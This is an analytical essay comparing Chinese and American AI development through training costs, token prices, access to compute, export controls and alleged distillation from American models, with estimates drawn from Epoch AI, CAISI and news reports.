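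Followers also save on research, which the formula doesn't include. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other companies knew the approach was worth paying for and could skip some of the dead ends. They can read published methods and hire people who know the unpublished ones, and some train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

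If followers skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their computing for final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai barely does. MiniMax's share depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models, its share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Both companies therefore still did a great deal of trial and error.

OpenAI nevertheless spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research computing. At *k* = 4, falling costs alone would produce a difference that large only if Z.ai were 27 months behind, far longer than any recent estimate of the Chinese lag. Z.ai may be unusually efficient, but OpenAI's budget also paid for more products and for research on models it had not yet released, so the two totals don't cover the same work.

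This limits what a low Chinese training cost can show. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model eight months later for 40% of the cost. At *k* = 4, the American company could also rebuild its old model for 40% of the original cost by then, so the saving doesn't show that China is catching up. A low Chinese cost would show convergence if a Chinese company reached the same level on the same date, for the same money or less, with both sides counting the same expenses. Grogan's comparison does not meet the conditions on level, date or expenses.

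Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini is fairer, because CAISI rated them about equally capable and both were on sale in April 2026. But OpenAI has not published what the small model cost to train, and it may have relied on a larger model that OpenAI had already paid for. Even a perfect comparison could show equal efficiency only at a level some way below the frontier.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the curve

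Amodei used the same reasoning in January 2025 to argue that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If training costs fall by a factor of four a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three or four times cheaper to train by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by a gap equivalent to a factor of two in computing, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. He thought V3 was on the trend "at best".

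Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than Amodei's curve predicts only if Sonnet cost more than $45 million. Outsiders can't check this because Amodei declined to give the exact number. The result also depends on *k*. With the older value of 1.68, the expected saving over a year shrinks to a factor of 3.4, and the threshold for Sonnet's cost falls to $19 million. Amodei's "a few tens of millions" suggests that Sonnet cost more than that.

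Amodei also had a stake in the answer, since the essay argues for tighter limits on chip sales to a competitor. *Anthropic CEO*, a critical reply on Hugging Face, objects that Amodei mixed two versions of Sonnet. The version that was clearly better than V3 at coding was a later update, not the one Amodei called seven to ten months older than V3. This objection weakens the estimate of DeepSeek's lag more than the argument about cost. A fairer comparison with the older Sonnet might remove the extra factor of two, but it would not change the yearly fall in cost.

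The best evidence that DeepSeek was more efficient than the trend is a comparison with Meta. Willison noted that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, on about the same amount of text. V3 looked like the stronger model and came out only five months later. If efficiency improves fourfold a year (*k* = 4), five months account for a factor of 1.8, and even *k* = 10 gives only 2.6, so DeepSeek clearly used computing more efficiently than Meta did.

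DeepSeek had a good reason to be efficient. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that Chinese companies lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek's engineers cut the memory V3 needs for long conversations and spread its work over chips with slow connections between them. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage over one of Meta's Llama models largely to such design advances.

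But Meta was not the most efficient American developer, and the evidence that DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic is much weaker. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much computing as o1, but calls its figure for o1 speculative. In January 2025, its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could adopt them. Chinese companies would have a lasting advantage only if they kept finding such methods faster than their competitors copied them, and there are too few cost figures since V3 to tell whether they do.

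### Token prices

Prices are easier to observe than training costs, but sellers can change them at any time. In April 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. By July, Fortune listed V4 at $0.87, a quarter of that price. The cut is weak evidence about ability, because DeepSeek could have lowered the price without changing the model.

The same list had GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and Kimi K3 at $15, which was seventeen times DeepSeek's price. The Decoder had listed the same $15 price in April for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Moonshot evidently thought customers would pay American prices for a model near the frontier. K3's price is better evidence of catching up than DeepSeek's discount, because a company can always sell a weak model cheaply.

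The output price is also a poor guide to what customers pay. An AI agent resends the whole record of its work to the model at each step, and sellers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored (cached input). The agents in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* used 75.1 billion tokens with DeepSeek's models, less than 2% of them uncached. At list prices, this cost about $3,300, or four cents per million tokens.

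### CAISI's cost per solved task

CAISI avoided some of these problems by measuring what each model's answers cost from start to finish, on tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. The results ran from 53% less to 41% more, so work that cost a dollar with the OpenAI model cost between $0.47 and $1.41 with V4 Pro. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

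| | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

New input cost more than twice as much on V4 Pro as on GPT-5.4 mini, but cached input cost a fifth as much. GPT-5.4 mini could therefore be cheaper for a customer who sends many long documents once each, while V4 Pro could be cheaper for one who runs agents for hours.

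CAISI says V4 Pro is more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability", but it compared V4 Pro with only one. Before measuring cost per task, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Filtering by token price is hard to justify in a study of cost per task, because a model with expensive tokens can still cost less per task if it uses few of them. The filter may not have changed the result, since an excluded model would have needed far fewer tokens to make up for a large difference in price. CAISI could have checked this by testing two or three more models.

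The comparison also leaves out the cost of tasks the models failed. For technical reasons, it excludes the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro's savings extend to unfamiliar work. Still, a US agency with reasons to prefer the opposite result found the Chinese model cheaper on most tests, which makes the finding more credible.

DeepSeek's later price cut probably made the result out of date. If all three of V4 Pro's token prices fell by three quarters and OpenAI's stayed the same, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper on every test. Seven months before its V4 Pro report, CAISI had found the reverse, with one American model costing 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 at similar performance over 13 tests. DeepSeek may have become more efficient between the two reports, but each result depends on the single American model in the comparison and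 on that month's prices.

### Margins and subsidy

Epoch AI put R1's price at $2.20 per million output tokens in January 2025, against $60 for o1. It attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, not to R1's design. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. The roughly thirtyfold saving therefore came partly from comparing DeepSeek with the most expensive American seller.

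SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* reports measured hardware costs of $0.08 to $0.26 per million tokens, depending on the chip, when Kimi K3 runs AI agents that write code. These averages mix different kinds of token, so they can't be compared directly with K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. But Moonshot's lowest launch price, $0.30 for cached input, was above the most expensive chip's average, so Moonshot could sell K3 on hardware like this without a loss on each token. It could also have charged less, since it sells output from K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size, for a third less.

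The calculation assumes that the chips are kept busy and are of kinds that Chinese companies cannot freely buy, and it leaves out the costs of staff and training. Those costs are large enough to make whole companies unprofitable. Expenses were two to three times revenue at MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The same was true of Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates spent $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic charged much more than the Chinese developers, yet American investors were covering losses of about the same proportion. The House chairmen's complaint about loss-making Chinese developers therefore doesn't establish that subsidy explains their low prices.

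## Access to computing power

Training costs and prices describe models that are already on sale. Computing power, or compute, is an earlier indicator of what a developer may achieve, because a new model takes months of computation to develop. Researchers use chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and the final training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Once the model is on sale, answering users' queries takes up chips that could otherwise be used to train its successor.

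Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, expects compute to matter more as AI improves. If AI systems do much of the research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States could slow its frontier development without giving up its main advantage over China, which is having nine times the compute rather than a research lead of a few months.

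### National totals

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China") (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which is possible because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. These records can miss chips that end up outside their declared destination.

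By these shares, the United States has about seven times China's compute, the same ratio Dan Wang uses in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much smaller ratio, putting the American share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures probably include ordinary servers, which are of little use for training large models, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's.

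Spending plans suggest that the gap will grow. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips, so lifting the export controls would not by itself close the gap.

### Laboratories and training runs

A single training run depends more on the chips one developer controls than on the national total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The last figure is fairly reliable because OpenAI disclosed the electric power of its data centres. Anthropic had much less at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI is less certain of the exact amount. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5%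 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%.

Estimates for individual training runs are less certain, and those for the largest American models are the least certain. Epoch AI labels its confidence in each estimate. The table lists six models from the second half of 2025, with their training compute in arithmetic operations and their scores on Epoch AI's general index.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Confidence | Score |
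|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

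GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher. These estimates don't cover flagship models from late 2026.

### How Chinese developers get chips

The H800s that DeepSeek used were an early example of the weaker chips Nvidia makes for China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later one, the H20, became hard to sell when Washington began requiring licences for it, and that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for its inventory. The H200 is far more powerful and exceeds the export-control threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Under a newer licensing rule, exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take manufacturing capacity from them. This makes licensed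 chips an unreliable supply for a Chinese developer planning a year ahead.

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese companies. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025.

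Moonshot depended heavily on this route. 陳 (2026) reports in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* ("Reuters: compute ban and anti-distillation measures delay Chinese AI models") that the company trains on rented capacity and looks for foreign suppliers first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

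Smugglers have also supplied China with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The low end is based on indictments and investigative journalism, and the median of 660,000 allows for undetected smuggling. If the median is right, about a third of China's compute was smuggled.

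*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts correspond to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million if the mix of chips were similar. That is within Epoch AI's range but twice its median, though some of the difference could come from chips smuggled in 2026.

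China's own chips add less computing power than its industrial strength might suggest. The Hudson Institute, which favours tight controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. Huawei is China's biggest AI chip developer but not its only one, so total Chinese output is somewhat higher.

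*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips do less computing with each unit of it.

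*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware is closing the gap in computing speed and data transfer. But better designs help only if factories can make enough chips, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 suggests they can't yet.

### Training and serving on Chinese chips

Chinese chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train one. A company can divide its users among many small groups of chips, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results for weeks, and a few faulty chips can stop it.

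Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, which shows that training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. But the Financial Times reported that August that repeated technical problems with Ascend chips had led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia for training R1's successor and use Huawei's chips for serving. Moonshot now plans to explore training on Chinese chips, according to 陳, but people familiar with the company say that capacity inside China cannot replace what it rents abroad. A flagship model close to the frontier and trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the export controls had become much less effective.

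Open weights reduce the need for Chinese chips to serve Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* how other companies run these models on American hardware.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the renting of computing power under a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

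The rule applies to whoever supplies the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked buildings.

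DeepSeek reported training V3 in two months on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same training would have taken five months on 750 chips. V4 Pro's main run probably required about three times as much computation, so it would have taken about 15 months. A company limited to the 750-chip threshold could run experiments and train small models, but it could not train a new flagship every six months.

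Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details could still change.

The market reacted quickly. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). 陳 cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300, a Blackwell chip, fell from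 $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. At the lower price, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year, several times the new threshold.

### What the delays can show

Reuters reported on 26 November that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule K4 would arrive in January 2027, but these people think it could slip to mid-2027.

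Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, which one of Reuters' sources partly blamed on better safeguards against distillation. The same source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions took effect late in November, so they can't explain much of the original delay, and only a further delay would be evidence about compute.

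The rule works as a natural experiment because it should hurt some developers more than others. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, while DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. If Moonshot slows down in 2027 and DeepSeek keeps its pace, reduced access to compute is the likely reason. If both slow down equally, the safeguards against distillation, which tightened at about the same time, become a better explanation. The comparison can only be rough because there are so few companies, and Moonshot is already adapting by renting more in Europe.

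Enforcement of the export controls is also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers one future in which Washington bargains the controls away and another in which it enforces them firmly, but thinks a middle path is more likely. If officials grant licences freely, a short Chinese lag will show little about how much compute matters.

The effect would be delayed because models that were nearly finished in November will still be released. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that a loss of funding will affect capability three to nine months later. If a loss of compute takes as long to affect capability, and the main loss comes in February when the 90 days run out, the effect should appear between May and November 2027.

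Anthropic forecasts that the United States will lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028 if the controls are tightened and distillation is reduced. If Washington lets the controls weaken, the company expects China to be competitive near the frontier by then. A lag that was still four months in late 2027 would therefore count against Anthropic's forecast only if officials had enforced the rule.

If China is catching up through better algorithms, K4 or a rival should be near the frontier early in 2027, despite the rule. Luong's argument about factories and small models implies that the rule will hardly affect adoption, because such models need few chips. If China is following at a steady distance, it is unclear what to expect, because the lag could depend on the rented chips or on something else.

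A late release of K4 would lengthen the measured lag even if the model were excellent. If no better open model appears, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag will reach five months by the end of January 2027 and ten by the end of June. Another Chinese developer could shorten the lag by releasing a better open model before K4, so K4's release date is stronger evidence about Moonshot than about China.

### Why so much compute has bought so small a lead

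China is much further behind in compute than in models. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If American compute grew at that rate, a country with a seventh as much would be where the United States had been about 20 months before:

ln 7 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.6 years

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the frontier. Interconnects calls it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead of open ones in late 2025 and early 2026, given the difference in compute.

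Greater Chinese efficiency explains some of this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored more than five points above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with about the same training compute, though OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it gave away. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. Most of those methods make a finished model cheaper to adapt or run, so they explain low prices better than success in frontier training. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Independent tests of this claim would be informative, because Z.ai needs such savings more than ever.

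Developers who follow the frontier save too little to explain the difference in compute. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold each year, a developer four months behind saves about a third, but China has a seventh of the compute.

Larger training runs may also bring diminishing returns. Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking came out 16 days apart in July 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba and scored two points higher, with overlapping margins of error. A month later, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth as much compute. Even if the speculative figures are off by a factor of three, the size of the final run did not predict the result well. But OpenAI may have needed many experiments to learn how to train GPT-5 with so little compute. Final runs took less than a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so weak returns on the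 largest runs don't show that total compute no longer matters.

Weak tests can explain a few months at most. Even CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is far below 20 months, and K3.1 Pro's lag on UK AISI's new networks was only about four. Interconnects argues that closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks measure poorly. That is plausible, but nobody has converted this difference into months of lag.

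America's added compute may not have had time to improve its models. OpenAI more than quadrupled its chips during 2025, and many of the new ones could have contributed only to models released in 2026. The large gains in hacking by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026 fit this explanation, but K3.1 Pro's short lag in November does not. If delay is the main reason, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 even if the new rule fails, because the American share of new compute has kept rising.

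The best explanation may be that the seven-to-one ratio overstates the gap in research compute. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. If other American developers did the same, while Chinese developers let other companies serve their models and used almost all their own compute for research, the ratio would fall to 3.5 to one. That still implies a lag of about a year. Rented chips could account for the rest. If Chinese companies rented two million H100-equivalents abroad, which is well within the estimated range, they would have doubled their supply and cut the ratio to 1.75 to one. At the same growth rate, that implies a lag of less than six months.

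Both assumptions favour China, since its developers serve some users themselves and may rent much less than two million. But the calculation shows that the lag can be small even if compute matters a great deal. It also makes the November rule a better test of whether rented chips have kept Chinese developers close. If they have, losing those chips should lengthen the lag by several months. If officials enforce the rule and the lag hardly changes, the developers either rented little or need much less compute than Anthropic supposes.

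## Whether progress depends on American models' outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may be one reason Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with so much less computing power. It gives them part of the benefit of a strong model that an American company paid to build, for the price of querying it. In September 2026, three US security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Chinese officials call it standard practice, and some researchers who train models think people exaggerate its importance.

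### How one model's answers train another

A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, to a strong model, often several times each. Some answers will be wrong, so the developer filters them. It can run the code, compare a result with a known solution or have another model grade the reasoning. It then trains its own model to reproduce the answers that passed, much as it would train on web text.

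Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to AsiaOne's account of the Reuters review. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

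"Distillation" originally meant only training one model to match the probabilities that another gives to each possible next word. Companies selling access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better description of what Chinese companies do, and calls using such data perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model.

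DeepSeek's experiments show what the method can transfer. The company trained several small Qwen models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI collected the results. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
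| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on multiple-choice questions in graduate science it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ability to work through standard problems step by step seems to transfer easily, but broad knowledge does not fit into a small model, however good the examples are. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

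Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards its successes. The model has to make these attempts itself because it is learning to correct its own mistakes. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing in this stage, and a company that buys answers from Claude still has to pay for that computing. According to Interconnects, this has made distillation from stronger models harder, and published Chinese research suggests that the laboratories there are excellent at reinforcement learning.

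### The accusations

The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 and Alibaba in June. An exchange is one request and its reply.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
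| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The Alibaba figure covers only 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic attributed about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to the four companies. SCSP, which compiled the figures in October, says that they are allegations by the company selling the service and that nobody has independently checked them. The total is also uncertain, because SCSP's headline gives 44.8 million exchanges but the four minimums add up to 45.35 million.

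The counts also don't show whether the companies trained on the replies, used them to clean up other data, or discarded them. But MiniMax's reported behaviour looks deliberate, since it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went much further than Anthropic in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added StepFun and Z.ai to the list and said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

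Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, though Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

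These oddities don't mean the campaigns were invented, and the agencies presumably know things they can't publish. But the public document has little evidence for its strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The agencies infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but to show how much it helped, the agencies would need to compare models trained with and without it.

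The House committees' third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They add that American firms are helping supply data for training Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner drew on the September advisory, and SCSP drew on Anthropic's disclosures, so the reports corroborate one another less than they might appear to.

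Reuters found more independent evidence in Chinese documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model that coordinates AI agents. These examples show that distillation from American models is routine in China and that researchers write about it openly. But they concern small or specialised models, so they are weak evidence of whether a flagship like Kimi K3 depends on distillation.

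### The replies

American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and distillation isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but they promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne.

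An American official familiar with those talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had a reason to favor the answer it gave.

Kevin Xu, who had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objected in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that people were treating three accused companies as the whole country. His objection is now somewhat weaker. The agencies named six companies, and Seth reported that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in July that "virtually all" of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models. But the six companies are accused of taking very different amounts.

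Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This isn't equivalent to copying American models' outputs, because the Chinese companies published their weights for others to use. But American companies still benefit from Chinese work, which reduces any advantage China gets from copying.

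### How much the answers are worth

Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimated from Anthropic's February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers, so the estimated Chinese total is large enough to improve a model noticeably. But researchers have often found that answers from a particular model make the model trained on them worse, and nobody can reliably predict when this will happen.

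Interconnects called DeepSeek's share negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges total 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, about enough to distil R1 into a small model. DeepSeek could have used them to train a model in a narrow skill, but they would have made little difference to the general ability of a model as large as V4 Pro.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier with several times less compute. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Epoch doubts that the savings could make up for having a tenth of the compute. It also warns that distilled models may do better on selected benchmarks than in general use,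 which would make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation has gained China six to nine months. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, a developer gains six months by halving that compute and nine months by cutting it to about a third. The several-fold saving that Epoch estimates would be worth at least that much, so Chhabra's estimate is not excessive. However, both figures are guesses, and most of Epoch's evidence concerns small models trained on the outputs of much larger ones.

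*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* puts the effect much lower. It argues that answers from frontier models give a model an excellent start in learning to reason, especially if the developer adds them well before the end of training. But it says they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects also doubts that distillation is crucial, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

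The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the agencies' account very well. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's general index, the gap between the countries was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of the narrowing had probably already happened. The gap then widened during 2025, as more companies joined the campaigns. This comparison isn't decisive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't prove what caused it, and credits Chinese engineers with real gains.

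The companies' results don't match their recorded use of Claude either. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, yet CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 200 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. MiniMax had far more exchanges than either, but none of its models has led the Chinese field. V4 Pro was newer and larger than K2.5, and DeepSeek may have relied on other American models. Still, if Claude's answers were the main reason for the companies' progress, one would expect their results to match their use of Claude more closely.

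### Chinese methods that distillation doesn't explain

A model's answers contain almost no information about its architecture or training methods. Chinese companies have published original work on both.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has processed, so long conversations take much less memory. Its group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning by removing the need for a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training procedure rewards each by how far its score exceeds the group's average. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and later used it to train R1.

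Moonshot developed MuonClip, a procedure for updating a model's weights that keeps very large training runs stable. DeepSeek has published a new way of passing information between a model's layers. Neither company could have gotten these methods from Claude's answers, however many it collected.

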